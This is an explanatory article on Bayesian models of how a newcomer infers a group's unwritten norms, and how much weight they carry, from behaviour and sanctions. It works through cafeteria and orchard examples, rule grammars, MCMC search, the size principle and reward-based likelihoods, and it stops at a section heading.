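# Bayesian inference of shared norms and their weights from behaviour and sanctions

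## What it means to infer a norm

Norm inference means working out a group's unwritten rules from what its members do and how they respond to one another. People do it whenever they change countries or jobs. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence treat it as a problem in probability. The rules are hidden causes, behaviour and reactions to it are the visible effects, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the causes from the effects. In the benchmark *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer, meaning an agent that doesn't know the group's norms, joins an established community in a simulated world. The newcomer has to infer the community's hidden norm from the other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions, while doing a task of its own.

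*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) illustrates the human version with a cafeteria. A traveller in a country they know little about walks into one. There is a rack for used trays at the far end but no sign about trays. One diner finishes eating, carries a tray the length of the room and puts it in the rack. Another walks off, leaving a tray on the table, and a third catches up and loudly scolds them.

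The first diner made the effort to walk to the rack, so they must have had a reason. Perhaps they like things tidy, or perhaps people here are supposed to return their trays. One returned tray isn't enough to tell which. The abandoned tray is evidence against both explanations, because the second diner evidently had no great wish to return it, and if there is a rule, it did not stop them from leaving it. But people do break rules, so there may still be one. The third diner had little to gain from the return of a stranger's tray but scolded the second diner anyway, which is hard to explain unless they thought the second diner had done something wrong. The traveller now has good reason to believe there is a rule, and less reason to suppose that the first diner likes things tidy.

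### Norms, sanctions and weights

A norm is a rule, shared by a group, that classifies behaviour as compliant or violating. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) represents a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's actions and situations and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The function needs the whole history because many rules have deadlines. For example, if diners must clear their trays before leaving, a diner still seated with a dirty tray has not yet violated the rule.

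An obligation is a norm that requires something to be done, and a prohibition is one that forbids something. In Oldenburg and Tan's notation, an obligation has a trigger, a condition that discharges it and a time limit ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps"), while a prohibition specifies actions that must not bring about a certain result. They add that one can restate either kind as the other, so the difference is not fundamental. For example, exactly the same behaviour violates "Return your tray before you leave" and "Do not leave while your tray is on the table".

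A sanction is a response by others to behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, ostracism, gossip and physical violence. Praise is also a sanction, since *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats anything that encourages or discourages a change in behaviour as one.

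Scholars disagree about whether sanctions are part of the definition of a norm. The theory of appropriateness defines normative behaviour by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) keeps that approach. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites anthropological work on norms without sanctions, and notes that people often comply even when nobody could catch them breaking the norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account on expectations instead. In her account, people prefer to conform if they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to.

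The dispute affects what a learner should conclude from unsanctioned violations. If a norm exists only where violations are sanctioned, a long run of open violations that draw no reaction is nearly conclusive evidence that there is no norm. If sanctions merely tend to accompany norms, the same run is still evidence against a norm, perhaps strong evidence, but the learner must also consider how often people in the group react to violations. Bayesian models take the second view. They assign a probability to a sanction occurring and weigh its presence or absence accordingly.

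Norm weight is how much a norm counts against other norms and against self-interest. It can be represented as a violation cost, the amount an agent subtracts from its reward for breaking the norm. Suppose the effort of walking to the rack lowers a diner's reward by 2. A diner who is sure of the norm will return the tray if the violation cost is 5, but leave it on the table if the violation cost is 1. In Oldenburg and Tan's model, the violation cost belongs to the individual agent and expresses how strongly that agent cares about complying. The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues study norm strength at the level of a whole culture, by how many norms it has, how far its members tolerate deviation and how severely they punish it. Individual and cultural strength can differ, since a group may punish a violation harshly while some of its members privately care very little about the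 norm.

### Why a norm is neither a habit nor a taste

The *Social Norms* entry uses morning toothbrushing as its example of a regularity that is not a norm, since people brush whether or not they expect others to. A norm can also exist without producing much of the behaviour it requires. The entry describes a study of the Ik, among whom starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch, and avoided accepting gifts so that they would owe nothing in return. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have seen few, but the rule of reciprocity explains why the hunters avoided situations in which it would apply.

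A norm also differs from a personal preference, and even from a personal moral conviction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes norms as standards of correctness that hold beyond the situation at hand, unlike idiosyncratic, momentary preferences. A diner may believe that everyone ought to return their trays even if the cafeteria has no such norm. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors' definition, quoted in the *Social Norms* entry, requires that a significant proportion of the group hold the relevant attitude and that a significant proportion know that others hold it. People's own views can differ widely from what they believe others in the group think. In one survey that the entry describes, every landlord interviewed would have rented to an unmarried couple, but the landlords thought that only half of other landlords would.

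So the scolding in the cafeteria is not conclusive. The third diner could be a crank with a private grievance about trays.

According to the *Psychology of Normative Cognition* entry, both children and adults tend to infer "people here should do this" from "people here do this", and a child will sometimes infer a norm from a single action. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a related failing in language-model agents, which copied the harmless quirks of a community's members along with the rule the community enforced.

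### Bayes' rule in the cafeteria

The calculation needs a few terms. The prior is the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. (The word misleads many people: a likelihood is a probability of the evidence, not of the hypothesis.) The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

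P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The same rule has a form that uses odds, which are the ratio of one probability to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, the odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other:

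posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | norm) / P(evidence | no norm)

In this example, the alternative to "diners must return their trays" is the no-norm hypothesis, that no norm governs the behaviour. The numbers here are invented. The traveller initially thinks the norm is half as probable as no norm, so the prior odds are 0.5. Nine in ten diners return their trays if the norm holds, and three in ten do so out of tidiness if it doesn't. When a diner abandons a tray, a bystander scolds them 40% of the time under the norm and 2% of the time without it.

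| Observation | Probability if the norm holds | Probability with no norm | Likelihood ratio | Odds of the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diner returns a tray | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A diner leaves a tray | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 0.21 |
| A bystander scolds the diner who left it | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 4.3 |

If these two hypotheses are the only possibilities, odds of 4.3 to 1 give a probability of about 0.81. The probability rises to 0.6 after the first tray, falls to 0.18 after the second and rises again after the scolding. Participants in Tan and Ong's experiment, who judged a similar story, also thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after someone enforced it.

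The final figure depends heavily on the 2% chance of a scolding when there is no norm. In a country where strangers scold each other over anything, and that chance is, say, 20%, the scolding's likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 2 and the odds finish at 0.43, which favours the hypothesis that there is no norm. A traveller who keeps the 2% but starts at odds of 1 to 20 also finishes at 0.43.

The table also multiplies evidence from three different people, which is valid only because a norm is shared. One diner's taste for tidiness is weak evidence about the next diner's, but a norm, if it exists, applies to all of them, so each diner the traveller watches tests the same hypothesis. Four more returned trays would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81.

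That multiplication assumes that, without a norm, diners decide independently. Suppose instead that the rack stands beside the only exit. Nearly everyone would then use it for convenience, so the probability of a returned tray would be about 0.9 with or without a norm, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. As in the tooth-brushing case, the odds would not change however many trays the traveller saw returned. Useful evidence would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from what happens to someone who leaves a tray behind.

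### Comparing each rule with no rule at all

To turn a likelihood into a probability, Bayes' rule in its first form divides by P(evidence), the overall probability of the evidence. Computing that term normally means summing over a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Candidate norms seldom form such a list. For example, "return your tray" and "leave nothing on the table" can both hold in one cafeteria, and a diner who clears everything away complies with both.

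Some candidate norms differ only in wording. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), give the example of a traveller who must get from *a* to *d* through either *b* or *c*. A norm that forbids going to *b* after *a* has the same effect there as a norm that requires going to *c*. No observation of that journey could distinguish the two norms, so it would be odd to split probability between them as if they were rival hypotheses.

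Cranefield and colleagues therefore compute each candidate's odds against the no-norm hypothesis, so P(evidence) cancels. This comparison is always valid because no candidate can hold if there are no norms, though several candidates can hold together. A learner can score many overlapping rules one at a time without working out how they relate. In their experiments, every candidate started at odds of 0.5, and after the observations the learner took the candidates with the highest odds to be the norms in force.

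The scores are not probabilities and cannot be added together, because two rules that each score 4 to 1 relative to no norm may be the same rule in different words. The 0.81 in the cafeteria example also held only on the assumption that there were no other possible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows in general terms that a probability calculated from a partial list of hypotheses is an upper bound, since including the missing alternatives can only lower it. Cranefield and colleagues also score each candidate as though it were the only norm in force, which is at best an approximation when several operate together. They defend this as a first step, in which they find the strongest single rules before considering combinations.

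### Existence, content and weight

There are three possible explanations for the abandoned tray. There may be no norm about trays. There may be a norm that exempts this diner, perhaps because they are a member of staff or because they ate off a paper tray that belongs in the bin. Or the norm may apply but carry so little weight that a person in a hurry ignores it. These explanations correspond to three separate unknowns: whether a norm exists, exactly what it says, and how much weight it carries.

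Psychologists separate the first two. According to the *Psychology of Normative Cognition* entry, people who enter a community must recognise that a norm governs some behaviour and then infer what the rule is. The scolding is much better evidence that a norm exists than of what it requires. If the traveller did not catch the words, the offence might have been the tray, the crumbs or a chair left in the aisle. Wynn and colleagues stress that real sanctions are often this uninformative, because people show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion without naming the rule.

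A norm's weight is easy to confuse with its existence because the two combine in a decision. In Oldenburg and Tan's formula, an agent subtracts each norm's violation cost multiplied by the probability that the norm holds. An agent that gives the tray norm a probability of 0.5 and a cost of 8 subtracts 4 for leaving its tray. An agent that is certain of the norm and puts the cost at 4 subtracts the same amount, so the two act alike. If dozens of diners then abandon their trays over a week and nobody objects, the first agent should come to doubt that the norm exists, while the second, already certain that it does, can only lower its estimate of the cost.

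For any of these unknowns, the learner can keep a posterior or a point estimate. A posterior assigns a probability to every hypothesis still under consideration. In the cafeteria, it gives 0.81 to the tray norm and 0.19 to no norm. A point estimate is only the single best guess, here "diners must return their trays", and doesn't record whether that guess was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than the alternatives. For a quantity such as a weight, the posterior spreads over a range of values. The *Inductive Logic* entry gives the parallel case of a bent coin where, given the evidence, the chance of heads might have a 0.95 probability of lying between 0.67 and 0.77. A point estimate would record one number, perhaps 0.72, without the range. A learner with a posterior can still act on a single answer. Some of Oldenburg and Tan's agents comply with every norm whose probability passes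 a fixed threshold, and continue to revise the probabilities.

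## Which rules the learner considers, and how plausible it finds them at the start

Bayes' rule shifts probability among the hypotheses a learner already has, but it cannot add new ones. Suppose the cafeteria's real norm exempts staff, but the traveller never considers rules with exemptions. Every tray a staff member leaves behind then looks like a violation. As the traveller sees more of these trays, they become surer that people here ignore the tray norm, or that there isn't one. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because its hypotheses don't include the true one.

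When the learner is a computer program, its hypotheses are all the norms that can be expressed in its rule language, which consists of a vocabulary and ways of combining the terms.

### Three rule languages

Cranefield and colleagues treat behaviour as movement between the nodes of a graph. They write norms in a small part of temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens when, and this gives them six types of rule. If a visit to the cafeteria is a path through places such as the till, a table, the rack and the exit, the types look like this:

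| Type | Cafeteria example |
|---|---|
| eventually(*n*) | Visit the till at some point |
| never(*n*) | Keep out of the kitchen |
| next(*c*, *n*) | From the table, go straight to the rack |
| not next(*c*, *n*) | Do not go straight from the table to the exit |
| eventually(*c*, *n*) | After sitting at a table, visit the rack before the visit ends |
| never(*c*, *n*) | Once past the till, do not go back to the buffet |

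In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) ran experiments on a graph with 35 nodes. Filling in the six norm types gave 1,932 candidate norms, seven of which were the real norms. The language used to express these norms can't refer to who is walking, what they are carrying or how long they take, so a learner that uses it could never find an exemption for staff or a ten-minute deadline.

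In Oldenburg and Tan's language, rules can refer to objects, roles and deadlines. Their agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river and earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One prohibition bars an agent from moving to a cell that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. Under one obligation, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

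Oldenburg and Tan combined up to three conditions with a range of numerical thresholds, and left out rules whose conditions could never hold or would always hold. The 68 remaining candidates include some that no sensible group would adopt, such as "If you're looking towards North, don't move at all". The river thresholds run from 30% to 60% in steps of five percentage points, so none of the 68 would be correct if the cleaners' real threshold were 20%.

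Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list of rules with a probabilistic grammar, which builds a rule piece by piece and attaches a probability to each choice. Their setting is a simulated robot arm that moves blocks of three colours and three shapes between three zones. The grammar can produce an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission that makes an exception to it. The condition of an obligation can contain further conditions without limit, so the grammar can generate infinitely many rules. For example, one rule might apply after a red block has moved to zone 1, and another only if a green square then moves to zone 2.

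### How a grammar sets the prior

The same grammar supplies the prior. A rule's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices made in writing it. In Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar, the first choice gives "no norm" a probability of 0.5, and all other rules share the remaining half. A longer rule takes more choices, and each one multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long rules start out less plausible than short ones. The grammar also makes "any" more probable than each specific colour, shape or zone, which favours general rules.

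As an invented example, suppose that for both colour and shape, "any" has a probability of 1/2 and each of the three particular values has a probability of 1/6. "Never put a block down in zone 1" uses "any" twice, so it starts out nine times as probable as "Never put a green square down in zone 1", which uses two particular values.

Giving shorter rules a higher prior also discourages redundant parts. Cranefield and Dhiman give the example of an obligation that doesn't apply to green triangles, combined with a permission to put green triangles in zone 1. The permission has nothing to override, so the rule means the same without it. Both versions predict the same behaviour, so the shorter one, which has the higher prior, stays more probable whatever the learner observes.

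Researchers who work from a finite list have tended to give every candidate the same prior. Oldenburg and Tan gave each of their 68 candidates a prior of 0.05. If the candidates hold or fail independently, the probability that none of them holds is 0.95 to the power of 68, or about 3%, compared with 50% in Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar. Equal priors also favour rules that are listed in many versions. The cleaner's duty to clean the river appears seven times, once for each threshold, so the probability that at least one version holds is about 30%, compared with 5% for the plain ban on entering other agents' property, which appears once. A designer who adds finer thresholds raises the prior of the whole family, probably without meaning to.

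Differences in starting probability have little effect once the learner has plenty of evidence, but a newcomer may not have much. Oldenburg and Tan's agents comply with a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. An agent that starts at 0.05 needs observations with a combined likelihood ratio of 361 to reach that threshold, compared with 19 for an agent that starts at 0.5.

People's starting assumptions seem to depend on what others have already taught them. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who learned prohibitions inferred that whatever the rules didn't mention was allowed, while those who learned permissions inferred that it was forbidden. Participants who learned one of each tended to assume that unmentioned actions were allowed, though less so when an action might do harm. A prior that puts the same weight on "no norm" for every kind of action leaves out this effect of possible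 harm.

### Searching an endless list

A learner cannot score every candidate if there is no end to them. Cranefield and Dhiman use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method that explores a probability distribution by a random walk. Here each position in the walk is a rule, and the walk proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a starting rule at random from the grammar, and check that the observations are possible under it.
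2. Pick one part of the current rule at random. It may be a single word, such as "square", or a whole condition.
3. Have the grammar generate a new part of the same kind, and put it in place of the old one.
4. Calculate an acceptance ratio, *r*, that compares the new rule with the old.
5. If *r* is 1 or more, move to the new rule. Otherwise move with probability *r*, and if the move fails, stay at the old rule and count it again.
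6. Repeat thousands of times, then discard the early part of the walk, which depends too much on the starting point.

In its basic form the ratio is

*r* = [P(evidence | new rule) / P(evidence | old rule)] × [parts in old rule / parts in new rule]

The prior doesn't appear because step 3 already accounts for it, where the grammar produces probable parts more often than improbable ones. P(evidence) doesn't appear because it cancels, as it does when a learner works with odds. Cranefield and Dhiman add a penalty for rules that explain the observations no better than "no norm" does, so the walk spends less time on rules unrelated to the task.

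Suppose the current rule is "Never put a green square down in zone 1". Step 2 picks "square" and step 3 replaces it with "any", giving "Never put a green block down in zone 1". Because the two rules have the same number of parts, the walk moves to the new rule with probability 1/2 if the observations are half as probable under it. Without occasional moves to a worse rule, the walk would get stuck at the first rule that was better than its immediate neighbours. As the walk runs longer, the share of its steps spent at each rule approaches that rule's posterior probability.

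### The block-moving experiment

Cranefield and Dhiman first tried the sampling method on the older travel problem with its 1,932 candidates. Precision is the share of an agent's behaviour under the inferred norm that complies with the real one, so it falls when the inferred norm is too lax. Recall is the share of all compliant behaviour that such an agent might produce, and it falls when the inferred norm is too strict. When 1% of journeys ignored the norms, sampling reached a precision of 68% and a recall of 90%, against 65% and 96% for the method that scores every candidate. When 30% did so, sampling was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. Scoring every candidate is therefore probably better when the whole list can be written out.

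The block-moving task has no such list. The true norm required the robot to put a block in zone 2 if the move came after a red block was placed in zone 1, except that square blocks were allowed in zone 3. The researchers varied how often the robot disregarded the norm, from 0 to 55% of executions, and ran three trials at each level. The observer knew this rate, which a real newcomer would have to estimate. Each trial used ten separate walks, or chains, of 4,800 steps each. The scores below are for an observer that adopts whichever rule appears most often in the pooled chains.

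| Executions that disregard the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.974 |
| 5% | 0.896 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 15% | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| 25% | 0.839 | 0.939 |
| 30% | 0.898 | 0.974 |
| 35% | 0.773 | 0.878 |
| 40% | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| 45% | 0.815 | 0.938 |
| 50% | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| 55% | 0.816 | 0.938 |

The scores fall only slightly as the robot disregards the norm more often, and with three trials per level, the fluctuations between neighbouring rows are probably noise. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because even a robot that had not learned the norm would comply in many executions. The obligation applies only after a red block has landed in zone 1.

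Identifying the rule itself is harder. Cranefield and Dhiman ranked the rules the chains visited by prior times likelihood. With non-compliance rates up to about 25%, the true rule or an equivalent one came first. Above that, some trials found neither. In some trials "no norm" had a higher posterior than the true rule. "No norm" starts with half the prior probability, the true rule is long and starts with very little, and frequent violations make behaviour weak evidence for a norm, so this result is not a fault in the search.

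The chains did not converge, however, and were still exploring different sets of rules when they stopped. A standard statistic called R-hat compares the differences between chains with the variation within each one. If chains that start from very different rules end up sampling the same distribution, R-hat should fall towards 1 as the chains get longer. In this experiment it rose on average from 1.05 to 1.24.

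If the learner only wants the best rule, it does little harm for ten chains to end up in ten different places. The product of prior and likelihood is exact for every rule visited, so this is still a reasonable way to search, as Cranefield and Dhiman also point out. It is a serious problem if the learner wants the whole posterior, because the share of steps spent at a rule no longer estimates the rule's probability. If five chains settle on one rule and five on another that is a hundred times less probable, the pooled sample makes the two look equally likely, and a learner that used it to judge the risk of breaking a norm would be badly wrong. The learner could instead rescale the exact scores of the rules it visited so that they add up to 1, but it would then give no probability to the rules the chains missed. The experiment is good evidence that sampling can find a usable point estimate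 in a language with infinitely many rules, but it does not show whether sampling can produce a trustworthy distribution.

### Why a few examples can favour a narrow rule

Even when the prior favours general rules, the likelihood often favours narrow ones. Suppose a cafeteria has 20 tables, 5 of them by the window, and the traveller hears three diners get scolded for leaving trays, all at window tables. The norm might cover only the window tables or all 20. If each scolding is a random draw from the cases the rule covers, the probability of any particular three window tables is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125, under the narrow rule and (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, under the wide one. The scoldings are therefore 64 times as probable under the narrow rule. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among the rules that fit the examples, the one covering the fewest cases gains the most, and its advantage grows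 exponentially with the number of examples.

The factor depends on how the examples reached the learner. If the traveller is sitting by the window and can't see or hear the rest of the room, every scolding they observe will come from a window table under either rule, so the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if a teacher picks cases without regard to the rule and then says whether each is a violation.

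Examples of compliance have the opposite effect. They most favour the strictest rule that fits them, because that rule permits the fewest actions. In the block-moving task, each compliant move would be twice as probable under a rule that permitted the robot one zone as under a rule that permitted two.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why people more readily learn rules about acts than rules about outcomes. A rule against dropping litter forbids a subset of what a rule against letting litter lie forbids, because the second rule also covers every failure to pick litter up. A child told off three times, always for dropping something, has good reason to infer the narrower rule. Other researchers had explained such distinctions by emotional reactions or an innate moral grammar, neither of which the size principle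 requires.

*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of someone doing something that caused an outcome. Participants extended the rule they learned to new actions and new outcomes, but they counted failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only if the examples included such failures.

Participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example, however, and with one example the size principle favours such a rule only modestly. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, therefore proposed that people also have a prior learned from other rules. Most rules people meet are about acts, so they expect the next one to be as well. Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and these participants were then more likely to read a new rule the same way. Three such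 rules had more effect than one. These results show that experience can shift the expectation, but not that experience created it, since evidence could also shift an innate bias.

The philosopher Joshua May raises a different worry in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). He points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning must also explain the wide rules that forbid them. The size principle can accommodate these rules if the learner gets the right examples, because a rule that covers only acts could not produce even one reproach for an omission. *Learning social rules* objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary, and that people can ask what a rule is for and extend it to cases that serve the same purpose. That is mainly an objection to stopping at the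 rules one has been taught. A newcomer still has to find out which rule the group holds, though a guess about the rule's purpose may help.

If every logically possible rule had the same prior, the size principle would lead to the absurd conclusion that the best rule is the one covering exactly the examples seen so far. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) make this point in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, and they measured how strongly people favour broader rules. They told 480 adults about an island with two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and showed them four violations of an unknown rule about clothing, all by members of one group. They asked whether the rule applied to the other group. With equal priors, a Bayesian learner's probability that it does depends only on the first group's share of the island's population.

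| First group's share of the population | Bayesian prediction with equal priors | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers move in the predicted direction, but adults favour the wide rule much more than the model predicts. Children aged five and six applied the rule widely whatever the group's size. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap between the adults and the model to a prior in favour of wide rules, but no single prior fits the table. If the share of adults who chose the wide rule is treated as its probability, the first row requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 for that rule, and the last requires only about 2 to 1. Many participants probably did not treat the four examples as random draws from the cases the rule covers, which would make the size principle weaker for them than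 the model assumes.

### Rules that produce the same behaviour

In the block-moving task, the learner also cannot tell some rules apart, whatever it observes. Cranefield and Dhiman compare a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 with a ban on putting any green block there. The only green block is a square, so the two bans permit the same moves. Oldenburg and Tan's learners had a similar problem. They often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river below that level, so nobody ever broke the supposed rule.

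Which of two such rules the learner adopts makes no difference while the task stays the same, but it matters once somebody adds a green triangle. A learner that kept only the ban on green squares would put the triangle in zone 1. A learner that kept both rules, with their probabilities, would assign some probability to the triangle being banned there, and could use another zone if doing so had no disadvantage.

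Equivalent rules can also distort the choice of a single best guess. Suppose that, given the evidence, the learner assigns a probability of 0.4 to "no norm" and 0.6 to a norm that the language can express in four ways, with 0.15 for each. The most probable single expression is "no norm", although a norm probably exists. A learner with the full distribution can add the probabilities of the four versions before it decides.

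### Language models as a source of candidates

Hand-written rule languages leave out most of what people know about norms. A person entering the orchard would think a duty to clean the river far more likely than a ban on moving while facing east, but Oldenburg and Tan's prior gives each a probability of 0.05. When they let a group of learners develop norms from scratch, that ban was among the ten norms that emerged most often. In 2024 they suggested that a large language model could provide the missing knowledge by acting as a prior over norms, translating a legal document into formal rules, or judging whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary English. They did not test any of these uses.

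A language model can propose rules that no designer thought to list. But its suggestions will tend to reflect norms that are common in its training text, and a newcomer most needs help with the norms that are peculiar to one group. Wynn and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents copy a community's harmless quirks along with its enforced rule, which suggests that a model that too readily treats common behaviour as required could build the same error into the learner's prior. If the model supplies the whole prior, any rule it never proposes has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. One safeguard would be to use the model's suggestions for part of the prior and reserve the rest for a grammar that can eventually generate any rule in its language.

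## Learning norms from what others do

Once a learner has candidate norms and a prior for each, it needs likelihoods for the behaviour it sees. Scoldings are rare in most places, so much of the evidence has to come from people's ordinary behaviour.

Behaviour is good evidence of a norm when it takes effort or sacrifice that the actor's own wishes don't explain. In experiments described in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants inferred that someone who ate a food wanted it, and wanted it more if eating it took more effort. But effort shows only that the person had some reason, which may be a private one. A gardener who walks around a lawn instead of across it may be fond of grass. If a jogger and a late courier also go around it, fondness for grass becomes a poor explanation, because the courier had a strong reason to take the shorter way.

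In Tan and Ong's models of how people infer norms, an observer pools evidence about a shared norm across people, but not evidence about each person's own desires.

### Choosing among routes

Cranefield and colleagues base their likelihood on a simple model of how an agent picks a plan, which in their experiments is a route. The observer must know where the agent is going and which routes it could take. The model works as follows:

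1. The agent lists every route to its goal.
2. It decides whether to comply with the norm. The probability that it does is the group's compliance rate, *c*.
3. If it complies, it discards the routes that break the norm and picks at random from the rest. Otherwise it picks at random from the full list.

For a route that respects the norm, this gives

P(route | norm) = *c* × 1/(number of allowed routes) + (1 − *c*) × 1/(number of all routes)

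For a route that breaks the norm, the first term is zero.

Suppose four equally good routes lead from the station to the cafeteria, and one crosses a courtyard. The candidate norm is "keep out of the courtyard", and the compliance rate is 0.9.

| Observed route | Probability if the norm holds | Probability with no norm | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three that avoid the courtyard | 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.325 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
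| The one through the courtyard | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

One walker who avoids the courtyard is weak evidence of a norm against crossing it, since three in four would avoid it even without a norm. It takes nine such walkers to outweigh one who crosses. But twenty avoidances in a row multiply the odds that the norm exists by about 190. Language-model agents seem bad at accumulating such evidence. In one *NormGym* run, a model kept a wrong belief through 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after committing a violation itself.

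The four routes may not be equally attractive, so the full formula gives each one a weight, which can stand for preference or expense. Suppose the courtyard is a shortcut that seven in ten people would take if there were no norm, and one in ten would take each of the other routes. The probability that someone takes a particular longer route is then 0.31 under the norm and 0.1 without it, so the likelihood ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.1. Avoiding a tempting shortcut is therefore much stronger evidence of a norm than avoiding one of four similar routes. Cranefield and colleagues gave all plans equal weight in their experiments, but expected realistic weights to help a learner identify norms sooner.

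The formula needs a special rule for norms that block every route. Cranefield and colleagues set the first term to zero for these norms, assuming that a compliant agent would give up its goal. Seeing anyone arrive at the cafeteria is then strong evidence against such a norm.

In experiments on a graph of 35 places, a learner that did not use sanctions started at a precision of about 55%. Its precision and recall rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. The experiments also tested an older method by Oren and Meneguzzi, which infers prohibitions from the states that agents avoid and obligations from the states they always reach. When 1% of the behaviour ignored the norms, the older method had adopted about 28 norms after five observations. Its precision and recall had both fallen to zero because the norms it had adopted ruled out every compliant plan. At the same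 point, the Bayesian learner had a precision of 60% and a recall of 86%, though in this comparison it could also learn from sanctions.

### Choosing by reward

Oldenburg and Tan derive the attractiveness of each option from what agents want. Their setting is the norm-augmented Markov game. An ordinary Markov game describes several agents acting in a shared world. In each state *s*, agent *i* takes an action *a*ᵢ, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state *s*′, and the agent receives a reward *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *s*′) that represents its personal desires. The norm-augmented version adds three things:

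- a set of possible norms, where each norm ν returns 1 if an agent's history *h* violates it and 0 if not;
- for each agent, a prior *P*ᵢ(*N*) over which set of norms *N* all agents comply with at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time;
- for each agent, a violation cost *C*ᵢ(ν) for every norm.

Each agent then acts to maximise an adjusted reward:

*R*′ᵢ = *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *s*′) − Σ_N *P*ᵢ(*N* | *h*) Σ_{ν in N} *C*ᵢ(ν) ν(*h*)

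The subtracted term is the expected cost of the norms the agent has broken, given its beliefs about which norms hold. The beliefs are indexed by *i* because agents in the same game may disagree.

To work out how probable another agent's action is under a candidate norm, the observer imagines being that agent. It assumes that the other agent knows the norm, and plans ahead on that agent's behalf. This gives each action a value *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward the agent could expect after taking it, with distant rewards discounted and violation costs subtracted. The observer then assumes noisily rational choice, in which agents choose better options more often but not always:

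P(*a* | *s*, ν) = exp *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*) / Σ_{a′} exp *Q*^ν(*s*, *a*′)

The planner treats obligations separately because planning for rewards and distant deadlines together is hard. When an obligation's trigger condition is met, the planner stops maximising the usual reward and searches for the best way to fulfil the obligation. Fulfilling it earns a reward of 1.

A simplified case shows how much one action can reveal. An agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land and can either take it or walk on. Walking on is worth 0. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition is worth −1. The other values in the table are for comparison.

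| Value of the apple | Violation cost | Probability of walking on, no norm | Probability of walking on, norm | Likelihood ratio if it walks on | Likelihood ratio if it takes the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 19 | 0.13 |

With the experiment's values, an observer would need to see ten refusals to raise the norm's probability from 0.05 to 0.95. Refusing a more valuable apple is stronger evidence, particularly if the observer assumes that violating the norm carries a large enough penalty to explain the refusal.

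The last column shows that the two likelihoods treat tempting violations differently. In the route model, a violation always multiplies the odds by 1 − *c*, however tempting it was. In the reward model, taking an apple worth 3 when violating the norm subtracts only 1 from the reward barely counts against the norm, because an agent that knew the norm would probably have taken the apple too. The reward model seems closer to how people judge others who give in to temptation. But it requires the observer to know what the other agents want and how much weight they give the norm, and Oldenburg and Tan made this easy by giving all agents the same reward for apples.

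### Updating one norm at a time

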